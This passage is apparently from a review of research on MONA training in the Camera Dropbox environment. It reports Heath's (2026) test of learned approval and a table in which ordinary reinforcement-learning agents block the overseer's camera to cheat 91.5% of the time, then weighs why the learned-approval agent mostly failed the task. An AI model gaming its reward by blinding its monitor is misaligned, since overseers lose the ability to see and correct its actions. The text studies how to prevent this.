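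In most of these experiments, the overseer was either a language model or a formula based on the desired behaviour. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tested approval that a program had learned from examples. Two simple classifiers estimated the probabilities that each move belonged to the intended behaviour and to the cheating behaviour. The difference between the two probabilities was the approval reward.

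| Training | Blocked the camera to cheat | Did the task as intended | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | about 1,000,000 |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% | about 1,000,000 |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The first two rows come from results Farquhar and colleagues had released, and only the last comes from a new training run. The agent with learned approval never cheated, but it failed the task about 88% of the time. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so its zero cheating rate is weak evidence of safety.

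The low success rate doesn't show that the learned approval was too harsh. The classifiers may have undervalued good moves, but their scores may also have been too noisy for the agent to learn from, or the training may have been too short, since the runs with exact approval were about 650 times as long. Most of the new configurations were also run only once, on a four-by-four grid, with training code that differed from the original.

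A fairer comparison would train agents with exact approval, learned approval and the ordinary reward for the same number of steps, with several runs of each. If exact approval also gave a success rate near 12% after 1,536 steps, short training would be the likely explanation. If it did much better, the problem would be the learned approval. Comparing the learned scores with the exact ones on good and bad moves would then show whether they were too low or inaccurate in general.
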